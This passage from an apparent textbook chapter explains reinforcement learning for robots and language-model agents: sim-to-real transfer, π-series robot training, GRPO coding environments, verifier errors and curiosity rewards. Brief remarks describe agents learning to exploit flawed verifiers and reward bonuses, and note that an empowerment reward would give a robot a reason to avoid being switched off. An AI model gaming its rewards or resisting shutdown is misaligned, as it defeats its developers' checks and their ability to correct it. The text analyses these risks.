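Choosing the ranges is difficult. If they are too narrow, the real robot falls outside them, and if they are very wide from the start, training is slow. Akkaya and colleagues therefore had the program adjust them during training. It began with a single simulated world that matched measurements of the real hand. From time to time it fixed one quantity at the edge of its range and tested the policy there, widening the range if the policy did well and narrowing it if the policy did badly. By the end, the cube's mass varied from 36 to 158 grams and gravity from 6 to 14 metres per second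 squared, compared with about 9.8 in reality.

They compared this method with manually set ranges on a simpler task, in which the hand turns a block to one requested orientation after another, up to 50 times in a row. Both policies trained for about two weeks with the same computing power. In simulation, the policy trained with automatic ranges averaged 40.5 successes and the one trained with manual ranges averaged 42.5. On the real hand, over ten trials each, they averaged 13.3 and 2.7. The simulated scores were therefore almost useless for choosing the better policy for the real hand.

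### OpenAI's Rubik's cube hand

For the Rubik's cube, an existing program calculated which faces to turn, and the agent had to learn only how to move its fingers. It received a reward of 5 for each completed turn or flip of the cube, lost 20 for dropping it, and received a smaller reward for progress towards the next goal. It accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience over several months, using 64 graphics chips and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each. The fleet of 100 robots would need about 156 years to collect that much experience.

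Akkaya and colleagues tested each policy ten times on the real hand. They used one fixed scramble, which takes 26 quarter turns of a face and 17 flips of the whole cube, or 43 successful moves in all. (Scrambling a solved cube is as hard for the hand as solving a scrambled one, and it is easier to set up.)

| Training | How the system read the faces | Average successful moves | Half the scramble | Full scramble |
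|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set ranges, about two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, about two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, months | Sensors inside the cube | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic ranges, months, widest | Sensors inside the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Same policy as the row above | Cameras only | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

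The best full result is two successes in ten trials, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The trend towards better transfer with wider ranges is more convincing, because it also appeared in the block task. But the policies trained on wider ranges also trained for longer and with more computing power, so the ranges may not account for all of the improvement.

The policy had a memory, which it seems to have used to infer the properties of the hand and cube. In 10,000 simulated trials, the first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around 4 seconds. Erasing the memory halfway through made the agent slower again until it readjusted. A separate small network could predict from the memory's contents, with more than 80% accuracy, whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. This adaptation resembles AdA's in XLand, except that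 the agent was learning about physics instead of hidden rules. The policy could still make several moves on the real hand when the team put a rubber glove on it or tied some of its fingers together.

Randomisation has to cover the relevant differences between simulation and reality, and engineers may not know all of them. Akkaya and colleagues tried to allow for unknown effects by using randomly generated networks to disturb the simulation. Physical conditions can also change. When they reran an older block-turning policy after modifying the hand and its surroundings, its average fell from 18.8 successes to 4.0.

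### Demonstrations first, then practice

Physical Intelligence mostly avoids the gap between simulation and reality by training on data from real robots. Its models, like Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models, are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The robot first learns to imitate people who steer it by remote control, so when it starts practicing, it doesn't have to discover the basics of a task by accident.

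Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, started with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many tasks and robots. After adding demonstrations of one particular task, they improved the model in rounds:

1. **Attempt the task.** Robots try it, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts an operator takes over briefly to correct a mistake.
2. **Predict the time left.** A second network learns to estimate, from the camera images, how many steps remain before success.
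3. **Grade the actions.** Suppose the network estimates 500 steps left, and 50 steps later it estimates 400. The robot has gained 50 steps on the prediction. If the gain exceeds a threshold for the task, the program marks those actions as good, and otherwise as bad. Corrections by an operator always count as good.
4. **Retrain.** The model learns from all the attempts, good and bad, with the grade as part of its input. When the robot later performs the task, its input asks for good actions.

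The reward behind this is very simple. If $T$ is the last step of an attempt, then

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t = T \text{ and the attempt succeeded} \\ -C & \text{if } t = T \text{ and the attempt failed} \\ -1 & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

where $C$ is a large constant. A robot that succeeds in 2,000 steps gets a higher total than one that succeeds in 3,000, and both do better than one that fails. The same reward works for shirts, coffee and cardboard, since only the person's judgement of success changes.

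Amin and colleagues compared the finished models with versions that had not yet practised on the robots. Throughput is the number of successful attempts per hour.

| Task | Success requires | Change after practice |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | Folded and stacked within 200 seconds | Throughput up by about half over two rounds, success above 90% |
| Varied laundry, measured on a button-up shirt | Folded and stacked within 500 seconds | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved, success still below 90% |
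| Double espresso | All steps within 200 seconds, with no spill or dropped part | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved, success above 90% |
| Cardboard box | Built and stacked within 600 seconds | Throughput doubled after two rounds, about 90% success at folding and labelling |

One robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. The company measured these results itself, but the tests are realistic and their time limits make them demanding.

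Practice took little robot time. Each round on T-shirts used 300 attempts of 200 seconds each, or less than 17 hours. Each round on boxes used 960 attempts, or at most 160 hours given the time limit. OpenAI's hand needed thousands of years because it started from nothing, whereas these robots could already do a passable job. They also explored only modestly. Amin and colleagues say that exploration relied on randomness in the robot's own behaviour and on human corrections, so the method is better at improving a known way of folding than at finding a new one.

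Each practised model specialised in one task. π0.7, which followed in April 2026, is a single model trained partly on recordings of the specialists' attempts. Physical Intelligence reports that π0.7 matched the specialists' success rates on all the tasks above and sometimes worked faster. It also folded T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms for which the company had collected no laundry data. Its success rate equalled that of expert operators who averaged 375 hours of remote-control experience but were trying the task on those arms for the first time.

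This is real generalisation across bodies, but it is hard to establish what the training data covered. After a long search for what could have taught the model about air fryers, the company found two recordings of a robot closing one and some material in a public dataset. The model had also learned from web images and human video, so nobody can say exactly how new the task was.

Companies that train agents in video games, such as General Intuition and Google DeepMind, have suggested that the skills will carry over to robots. This is still a company claim, and the SIMA 2 tests described earlier all took place in games and simulated worlds, where a key press produces the same movement every time and nothing wears out. Comparing agents with and without simulated training, as suggested earlier, would test the claim if it were done with real robots.

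### Judging success from cameras and people

OpenAI's team trained in simulation, where the reward and the network that estimated values both used the true state of the cube. No program can look up the true state of a real cube, so the team had to measure it. A motion-capture system tracked the fingertips, three cameras tracked the cube, and custom sensors inside the cube read the angles of its faces. These sensors were still off by about 6° on average. When the team used the cameras instead of the sensors to read the face angles, the best policy's average fell from 26.8 moves to 12.8 with the same hand.

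Some physical tasks are easy to score without sensors inside the object. For example, a gripper closes further when it misses an object than when it holds one. But such sensors don't help with laundry, and no simple measurement can establish whether someone would accept a folded shirt. In Amin and colleagues' tests, human raters therefore scored each attempt on several aspects of quality, and the team combined these scores into a single verdict. In *π0.7*, the technical paper on the later model, Ai, Amin and colleagues likewise had people mark when a robot made a mistake, and gave each recording a quality score from 1 to 5. A learned model could do some of this judging, but it would have problems of its own.

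People can judge a few hundred attempts per round, but judging QT-Opt's 580,000 grasps would be much less practical. At ten seconds per grasp, it would take about 1,600 hours.

What raters check also changes what the robot learns. In one experiment, Amin and colleagues counted a T-shirt as folded only if the collar was centred and facing up. They started from a position in which the existing policy often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no corrections from operators, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. If nobody checks the seams, a robot that strains them is rated the same as a careful one, and the penalty for each step favours whichever is faster.

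## Software environments for training language-model agents

People do a great deal of their work on computers. An agent practising this work has no physical body to damage, engineers can undo its mistakes by restoring a saved copy of the machine, and a program can often check the result. Developers now build hundreds or thousands of software environments for language-model agents.

### What such an environment contains

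The agent needs a written task and somewhere to carry it out, often a container, which is an isolated set of files and programs that behaves like a separate computer. Engineers can delete the container and start a new one from the same state. The agent acts through tools, such as a command line, a search engine or a Python interpreter. At the end, a verifier checks the result and returns the reward.

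*GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025) offers a free library that gives many such environments the same two commands. "Reset" starts an episode, and "step" carries out one action and returns the result. To add a command-line task, a developer supplies the instructions, a set of tests and a recipe for the container.

An agent has to practise with a tool to benefit much from it. Before RL, a small model averaged 35.3% on five sets of maths problems without Python and 36.2% with it. After RL, the averages were 41.4% without Python and 49.8% with it.

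Liu and colleagues treat each complete response as one action, whereas *DéjàQ* treats each token as one. Using complete responses keeps the number of steps in an episode low enough for discounting to be useful. In one test, the agent had to find a hidden number between 1 and 50 and learned after each guess whether to go higher or lower. Only discounting gave the agent a reason to use fewer guesses. It needed fewer when the discount factor was lower, and its average approached 5.6, which it could reach only by halving the remaining range each time.

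### One coding task, from prompt to reward

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report by DeepSeek, explains how the company built coding environments from GitHub. DeepSeek collected millions of bug reports paired with proposed fixes and kept those with a clear description, a working fix and tests. An agent then installed the software that each project needed. DeepSeek accepted an environment only if the known fix made at least one failing test pass and broke no test that had passed before.

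Suppose the fault is that a calendar program puts meetings on the wrong day after 29 February. One attempt might go as follows:

1. The training system starts a new container with the calendar as it was before the repair, and gives the model the user's description of the fault.
2. The model writes a command, such as a search for "leap year" in the code. The container runs it, and the output becomes part of the text the model reads next.
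3. The model opens a file, changes a line and runs the calendar to look at the dates. It may issue dozens of commands.
4. The model reports that it has finished, or it reaches a limit on the number of steps.
5. The verifier runs tests that the model has not seen. One checks a meeting in March of a leap year, and the others check that the rest of the calendar still works. The reward is 1 if all of them pass and 0 otherwise.

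### From eight attempts to a training signal

The training system makes several attempts at the same task, each in an identical container, and compares them. If $R_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = R_i - \text{mean}(R).$$

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the attempt's own reward. If a pass earns 1, a failure earns 0, and 3 of 8 attempts pass, the mean is 0.375. Each pass then has an advantage of +0.625, and each failure has −0.375. Training makes the tokens in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely, in proportion to these advantages. DeepSeek uses this subtraction. The version in *GEM* also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, here 0.484, which gives about +1.29 and −0.77.

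GRPO gives every command in an attempt the same credit. If the model wastes ten commands on the wrong file and then repairs the calendar, training reinforces the wasted commands too. Liu and colleagues found that GRPO worked reasonably well on puzzles that need one response. In games such as Sudoku, where the agent earns rewards along the way, it did worse than methods that credit each turn separately.

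If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the task. A model that solves a task 1% of the time fails all eight attempts in 92% of groups.

Pretraining matters so much because it makes a correct attempt far more likely. Suppose the repair to the calendar is 20 tokens long and the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. An untrained network that picks tokens at random would write that repair about once in $10^{100}$ attempts, whereas a pretrained model may succeed one time in ten.

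Even a pretrained model may need help before RL can improve it. DeepSeek first used written instructions to get its model to combine reasoning with tool use. The results were unreliable, but the occasional good attempts gave RL something to reinforce.

### How developers multiply environments

Some developers write programs that generate puzzles. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 100 generators of adjustable difficulty, each with a verifier, for tasks in algebra, logic, graphs, games and other areas. In one experiment, a model had to spell words backwards, beginning with three-letter words and moving to longer ones when it succeeded more than 70% of the time. It learned faster than a model that trained on all lengths from the start, and it ended up better even on the longest words. *TRON* (2026) extends the approach to visual reasoning with 520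 generated environments.

Other developers have language models write the environments. DeepSeek's agent gathers data on a subject such as travel, stores it in a database and writes tools for querying it. It then proposes a simple task, with a solution and a verifier, and makes the task harder in stages. One resulting task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou that never repeats a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction, with a limit on meal costs that depends on the price of the second night's hotel. Finding a valid plan takes a long search, but a program can check one quickly. DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. On a random sample of 50 tasks, the company's earlier model succeeded 12% of the time and the best competing model 62%.

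Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model*, had GPT-5 write 1,000 imitation online services, such as shops and booking systems, starting from a list of 100 popular website names. Each environment has a database, and the average one has 35 tools and almost 2,000 lines of code. When the code crashed, the system sent GPT-5 the error message and had it try again. The whole process cost about $57 per 100 environments. Two language models inspected 100 of the environments, and one found bugs in 74% while the other found bugs in 83%. Most bugs affected only a few tools or unusual inputs, but they made between 11% and 14% of the tasks impossible.

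Developers are also trying to make generated tasks more realistic or better suited to the agent:

- *Terrarium* (2026) builds a copy of a particular app from web search results and recordings of agents using the real one.
- *IQuest-Q1* (2026) makes new coding tasks by altering environments that already work, for example by inserting a fault.
- *Envs-FORGE* (2026) looks for the alteration that will bring an existing task close to the limit of the agent's ability.
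- *SPADE* (2026) trains the model that designs environments alongside the agent, with a form of regret as its reward, much as PAIRED did with mazes.

### How often verifiers are wrong

DeepSeek's check on its coding environments shows that the tests accept one correct repair, but they may still reject others. For example, the original programmer may have added a function called "leap_offset" that the tests call by name, even though the description of the fault never mentions it. An agent that repaired the calendar without adding a function of that name would fail.

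In February 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark that tests agents on real GitHub issues. It examined 138 problems that models often failed (27.6% of the benchmark) and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. The true share is at least 16%, since OpenAI didn't examine the remaining problems, but it is probably well below 59.4%, because faulty tests would be concentrated among the problems that models often fail. People had checked these problems by hand before publication, so automatically built environments may well have more errors.

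A wrong verdict on one attempt also affects the other attempts at the task by changing the mean reward. Suppose 3 of 8 attempts are correct but the verifier rejects one of them. The mean falls to 0.25, and the rejected solution gets an advantage of −0.25, so training discourages it. If the verifier instead accepts all three and one wrong solution, the mean is 0.5 and the wrong solution gets an advantage of +0.5. Agents can learn to seek out wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. Even for maths answers, which look easy to check, Liu and colleagues found that small differences between grading programs changed reported scores substantially.

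Wang, Xu and colleagues deal with unreliable checks by having GPT-5 set the reward after reading both the verifier's findings and the record of the attempt. An eight-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 65.9% on a test of calling software functions, compared with 60.0% when code alone set the reward. Using a language model as the judge adds a different source of error, because its rewards for the same attempt can vary. When GPT-5.1 judged each of 100 attempts five times, its reward had a flip rate of 9.2%.

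### The bet on thousands of environments

*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Patel, 2026) describes the main research bet at AI companies, which is that training models on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of varied environments will teach them general skills, such as working for weeks on a vague problem despite errors and setbacks. Models learn very inefficiently during training, but companies pay for it once and spread the cost over billions of uses. On this view, a model could pick up a new job by reading and remembering what happens during a long session, without further training.

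Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, doubts that checkable tasks are enough. A domain must also be "grindable", meaning that many agents can attempt the same task in parallel from the same starting point. A thousand agents can each repair their own copy of a program, but if they all practised the same purchase on Amazon, the company would detect and block them. Patel thinks this partly explains why agents have improved more slowly at using ordinary apps and websites than at coding, even though a program can easily check whether an order went through. He also cites other causes, such as the shortage of good visual data in pretraining.

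Copies of apps would solve this, and Patel expects rapid progress once AI systems can write them well. *Agent World Model* and *Terrarium* are early attempts. But Patel sees no such solution for running a business, winning a court case or helping a candidate win an election. The results may take months or years, and nobody can rerun an election with one speech changed to find out whether the speech mattered. An agent would have to learn from a handful of real attempts, and current training methods work badly with so few.

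A developer could have a language model play the voters, but the experiments in *Agent World Model* give reason for caution. When GPT-5 simulated the services' responses, the trained eight-billion-parameter model scored 52.5% on the function-calling test, slightly below its score before training. Its score on customer-service conversations rose from 26.4% to 31.3%, a smaller gain than that of the model trained on working code. Voters are much harder to imitate than a shop's database, and a campaign might win over simulated voters only because of mistakes in the simulation.

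The bet could still succeed if abilities transfer. A model that had learned to plan, test its assumptions and recover from errors in software could apply those habits to a campaign without training on one. Patel accepts that this is an open empirical question, but he suspects the abilities would not transfer that far, partly because Dario Amodei of Anthropic told him that models can do worse on texts longer than those they trained on. This is weak evidence about campaigns, and Patel admits he may be reading too much into it.

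### Training on some domains and testing on others

Researchers can measure transfer over shorter distances. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) describes a strict test in which an agent trains on one environment and then faces others whose states, actions and rules may be very different. Stojanovski and colleagues ran a version of this test with a three-billion-parameter model and several kinds of puzzle. The table shows some of their results and those of Wang, Xu and colleagues, who trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 526 of their own environments. All scores are percentages.

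| Study | Training | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stojanovski and colleagues | Algorithmic puzzles | Algebra | 23.8 | 52.9 |
| | Algorithmic puzzles | Geometry | 0.8 | 23.2 |
| | Logic | Graphs | 19.8 | 28.9 |
| | Logic | Games | 8.4 | 7.6 |
| | Algebra | Abstract grid puzzles | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| Wang, Xu and colleagues | Generated services | Calling software functions | 53.8 | 65.9 |
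| | Generated services | Customer-service conversations | 26.4 | 33.5 |
| | Generated services | Real online services | 6.7 | 11.2 |

The gain in algebra is large for a model that practised only algorithmic puzzles. But a model that scores 0.8% in geometry before training may be presenting its answers in a form the checker can't read, and part of its later gain may come from learning the format. Gains on outside tests also varied by model. After training on generated maths problems, one model rose from 48.5% to 58.2% on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, while another rose only from 45.1% to 46.2%. On easier school problems, both gained half a point, which is within the margin of error.

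In Wang, Xu and colleagues' experiments, scores improved most on easy tasks. They rose from 53.6% to 80.3% on the simplest function-calling tasks, but only from 43.9% to 45.0% on the hardest. The model became more reliable at using tools but only slightly better at long, difficult work, which matters most to the bet that this kind of training can produce general intelligence.

Training on a wider variety of environments helps, up to a point. A smaller model became much worse at outside tests after training on only 10 environments, but improved with 100 and again with 526. *Agent-World* (2026) reports a similar pattern with up to 1,978 environments. Its average score on four selected tests rose from 18.4% with none to 38.5% with all of them, and most of the gain came from the first 500. However, the whole increase can't be attributed to RL, because the starting score is the original model's,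 and the trained models had also learned to imitate 40,000 recordings of another model at work before RL began.

Independent tests may also give less favorable results. The *Agent-World* team tested the eight-billion-parameter model from *Agent World Model* and found a clear gain over the original model on customer-service conversations, but none on two other sets of tests. One was a later version of the function-calling test on which Wang, Xu and colleagues had reported a gain of 12 points.

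DeepSeek found that RL on its generated tasks alone substantially improved a model on three outside tests of tool use, whereas RL only in coding and search environments did not. The generated tasks probably resembled the tests more closely, since both involve looking up records and calling functions. Training therefore transferred to some related tasks but not others, and these results don't show that practice at booking imaginary hotels would help with something as different as winning an election.

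### New abilities or more reliable old ones

RL might improve a model's score without teaching it anything new. To investigate, researchers measure pass@$k$, the number of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Pass@1 measures how reliably the model solves problems, while pass@256 shows roughly how many it can solve at all.

Pass@1 and pass@64 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves problem A in 50% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After RL, it solves A in 95% of attempts and B in 0.1%. Its average pass@1 has risen from 26% to about 48%, but its average pass@64 has fallen from 86% to 53% because it now rarely solves B even in 64 attempts.

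Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared several families of models before and after RL with verifiers. They concluded that the base models already contained all the trained models' lines of reasoning. *What Broke & Why* reports the same crossover in a 14-billion-parameter model, with RL raising pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowering pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that, in the models it studied, RL changed which answers the models gave but not how they represented arithmetic errors internally.

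*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) replies that a falling total can hide real gains. It tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts and found that some became solvable during RL. The model stopped solving other problems, so the overall score fell. This is a good objection to using the total alone, but it doesn't prove that the newly solved problems were beyond the base model, because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

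In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), training raised both pass@1 and pass@256 in three families of models. The method finds problems at or beyond the limit of what the model can solve, provides guidance from a teacher, and then uses RL to consolidate what the model learned. Because the teacher supplies the new ideas, this is better evidence that RL can consolidate an ability than that it can discover one.

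The distinction between gaining a new ability and becoming more reliable at an existing one matters less for agents than for maths problems with one short answer. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and the agent must get every one right. An agent that succeeds at each step 90% of the time will finish about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step, it will finish more than one time in three. RL would only have made the agent more reliable at things it could already do, but for any practical purpose it would have a new ability. Greater reliability doesn't help when a task needs an idea that the base model never produces. The agent then depends on luck, a teacher or a better way of exploring.

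### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing the bet, because agents have to learn unfamiliar games. People can solve all of its environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. Whatever the cause, scores rose sharply within six months on a test designed to reward learning on the spot.

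Outsiders can't tell whether RL environments caused the gain, because the companies have not published how they trained these models. The gain may come from thousands of varied environments, which would support the bet, or from better pretraining, more computation per move, or practice on games that developers built to resemble the test. The harness also affects the score. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on a second harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for managing what the model keeps in its context. To isolate the effect of the environments, a company would have to train the same base model with and without them, using the same amount of computation, and test both versions on the same harness.

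Even that experiment would not answer Patel's objection. Developers can copy a game and replay it as often as they like, so an agent could succeed at unfamiliar games and still fail in a domain that allows only one attempt.

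## Internal rewards that make an agent explore

An agent in an unfamiliar game must find a reward before it can learn from it. Suppose the game gives a reward only after ten correct choices in a row, with four options each time. An agent that chooses at random will succeed on average once in $4^{10}$ = 1,048,576 tries, which takes about four months at ten seconds a try. If the game requires twenty correct choices and each try still takes ten seconds, the agent will need about 350,000 years.

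RL researchers call such a reward sparse. Designers could reward every correct choice along the way, and the agent would then need about four tries per choice, or 40 in all. But they would have to know the correct choices already. An internal reward avoids this, because a program computes it from the agent's own learning or predictions. The training code adds it to the designers' reward:

$$r_t = e_t + i_t$$

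Here $e_t$ is the designers' reward and $i_t$ the internal one. Despite the name, the agent's policy cannot set $i_t$.

The simplest internal reward depends on how often the agent has visited its current state. If it has been there $n$ times, it receives $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. This works in a small maze, but an agent that sees through a camera almost never gets exactly the same image twice, so nearly every state would look new.

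### Rewarding prediction errors

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, rewarded an agent for failing to predict the results of its own actions. The reward function takes the current observation, the action and the next observation, and returns the size of the prediction error. If the error were measured over every pixel, an agent outdoors could collect reward forever by watching a tree instead of exploring, because nobody can predict how leaves move in a breeze.

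They therefore trained a network to look at two successive observations and work out which action the agent had taken between them. This network learns features $\phi$ that describe what the agent's actions affect, and it has no reason to describe the leaves. A second network predicts the next features, $\hat\phi$, and the reward is

$$i_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

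where $\eta$ sets the scale. Suppose there are two features, $\eta$ is 1, and the network predicts (0.2, 0.5) when the true values are (0.6, 0.2). The reward is (0.4² + 0.3²)/2 = 0.125. If practice cuts both errors to a tenth, the reward falls to 0.00125, and the agent can earn more somewhere else.

In a 3D maze based on the game *Doom*, the agent received the designers' reward only when it found a vest 270 steps away. An agent without a curiosity bonus never found the vest, while the curious agent learned to find it every time, even when noise covered 40% of its view. With the vest 350 steps away, a version of the curious agent that predicted pixels always failed, while the version that used learned features succeeded in two thirds of its runs. This result is encouraging but uncertain because each method had only three runs.

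Pathak and colleagues also trained an agent on *Super Mario Bros.* with no reward from the game. It got through more than 30% of the first level and learned to dodge enemies, probably because dying kept it in familiar places. It got stuck at a pit that takes an exact sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross. The agent couldn't learn from falling in that anything lay beyond the pit, so it again had to find a long sequence by chance.

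### Curious agents and the noisy television

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports a larger test in 54 environments, again without the designers' reward. A curious agent using features like Pathak's outscored a random agent in 75% of the Atari games. In *Breakout*, for example, breaking bricks produces new patterns, so curiosity happens to raise the score. The researchers suggest that designers arrange games so that progress brings novelty. If so, the result may not carry over to worlds that nobody designed for players.

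Curiosity also doesn't always match the purpose of a game. A player has to end the rally to win a point in *Pong*, but when curious agents controlled both paddles, they learned to keep the ball in play for so long that the emulator broke down.

The noisy television thought experiment illustrates the best-known weakness of prediction error as a reward. In it, an agent finds a screen showing random pictures. Burda and colleagues put such a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The agent learned to reach its goal far more slowly than without the television, though in some runs it eventually reached it reliably.

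Suppose one feature of the picture is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The best prediction is 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 however long the agent watches. In a new corridor the error may start higher, but it falls as the agent learns. Pathak's features ignore leaves that the agent can't affect, but here the agent's action changes the picture. That is probably why the features didn't solve the problem.

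### A random network that measures novelty

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) changed what the agent has to predict. A neural network with random weights, which is never trained, turns each image into a list of numbers. These numbers have no meaning but are always the same for the same image. A second network learns to reproduce them for the images that the agent has seen. The reward is the second network's error when it is given the new observation. This error is usually large for unfamiliar images and small for familiar ones.

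With this method, the reward for watching a television with a fixed set of channels fades once the agent has seen every channel often enough. This happens because the random network's output depends only on the picture already on the screen. Endless static is a harder case because each image is new, so the reward fades only if the second network learns how the random one responds to static in general.

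The researchers compared the method with an agent that received no bonus and one that received a bonus for failing to predict the next observation. The table shows average final scores on six Atari games with sparse rewards.

| Game | No bonus | Prediction error | Random network | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| *Venture* | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
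| *Gravitar* | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| *Private Eye* | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| *Solaris* | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| *Pitfall!* | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an unintended case of the noisy-television problem led the agent rewarded for prediction errors to go back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated an action at random, so at the doorway it was impossible to predict which room would come next.

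The random network helped greatly in three games and little or not at all in the others. Most runs used almost two billion frames, roughly a year of continuous play. Even then, the agent rarely finished the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, which has six doors and only four keys. To open the last two doors, the agent has to save two keys and give up the immediate reward for opening nearer doors. Burda and colleagues conclude that the bonus is enough for exploring the consequences of short-term decisions but not for a plan this long.

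The bonus also had a side effect. Once the agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull or stepped between laser gates, possibly because dangerous situations are hard to get into and therefore rare in its experience. This is harmless in a game, but a robot with the same bonus would have an incentive to seek out near-accidents.

According to *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023), the method also depends on a suitable choice of the random network's starting weights. The reward disappears as the second network learns, possibly before the agent has found what its designers wanted it to find.

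### Learning progress and empowerment

An agent can avoid the noisy television if its reward measures how much its predictions have improved. The inputs are the prediction errors before and after the agent learns from an experience, and the reward is the difference:

$$i_t = L_{\text{before}} - L_{\text{after}}$$

Learning progress rewards the agent by how much its error falls. A random channel gives 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, a puzzle on which the error falls from 0.25 to 0.20 gives 0.05, and a puzzle the agent has already mastered gives 0. This is similar to selecting tasks by learnability, except that learning progress gives no reward for the room where a coin toss decides which door is right.

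*Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity* (2020) describes rewarding progress as a more complete solution to the problem of random noise than predicting in learned features. Progress is hard to measure because the program has to compare the model's predictions before and after each update, and a single update may change them very little. Pathak and colleagues knew of no computationally feasible way to do this in 2017, and Burda and colleagues chose the random network partly because existing methods were hard to run on many copies of a game at once.

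Empowerment measures how much control an agent has over its future states. The inputs are the available actions and a model of where they lead, and the output is a number of bits:

$$\max_{p(a)} I(A; S')$$

Empowerment is the most information that the agent's choice of action $A$ can carry about the resulting state $S'$. If the result of each action is certain, empowerment in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct results. A robot that can step in any of four directions has 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves leave it where it is, so there are three distinct results and about 1.6 bits. If all four moves are blocked, there is only one result and empowerment is zero.

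A television that changes channel at random adds nothing to empowerment, because the agent's choice doesn't determine the picture. But a working remote control with 100 channels offers about 6.6 bits, so the agent might stay near an ordinary television. Empowerment also takes a lot of computation over long periods, since ten steps with four actions each already allow over a million sequences. A robot that is switched off controls nothing, so this reward would also give it a reason to avoid being switched off.

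### The best reward for a limited learner

Designers who add such a bonus are rewarding something they don't want for its own sake. In 2010, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, defined an optimal reward framework that explains why this can make sense. The designer has a measure $F$ of how well an agent's whole history $h$ went, and chooses a reward $r$ from some set $\mathcal{R}$. The best choice is the one that leads this particular learner to the highest average $F$ across the environments it may face:

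$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[F(h) \mid \text{the agent learns from } r\right]$$

With a perfect learner, the designer could use $F$ as the reward. But the kitchen robot with a discount factor of 0.5 preferred wiping the worktop to running the dishwasher, even though the dishwasher brings more reward in total, which is what the designer cares about here. If the designer adds a bonus of 1 for loading the dishwasher, the discounted total for running it rises from 1 to 2, above the 1.75 for wiping, so the robot chooses it. The designer doesn't value loading in itself, and a more far-sighted robot wouldn't need the bonus, but rewarding loading gets this robot to produce more of what the designer values.

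Finding the best reward can take a long time because each candidate requires a new round of training. Testing 50 candidates for two weeks each would take almost two years on a single machine. Reward hacking is also a risk, since a robot that earned the bonus every time it loaded a plate might load and unload the same plate all day.

Singh and colleagues applied the framework to evolution and ran two computational experiments to examine which rewards lead to evolutionary success. *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, an earlier paper by Singh, Lewis and Barto, also places reward in an evolutionary context. Reproduction is a very sparse reward. An animal may live for years before it has any offspring, and it can't learn from the extinction of its own line. On this view, natural selection acts as the designer and favours animals whose inborn rewards lead them to survive and reproduce. Eating when hungry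 serves that end fairly directly, whereas exploring serves it indirectly, by giving the animal knowledge it may use later.

In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis conclude that internal and external rewards lie on a continuum, with no sharp line between them. This makes curiosity less mysterious, but it doesn't identify the best form of curiosity for a machine, because that depends on the machine's limitations and environment.

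### Thirteen agents on an island

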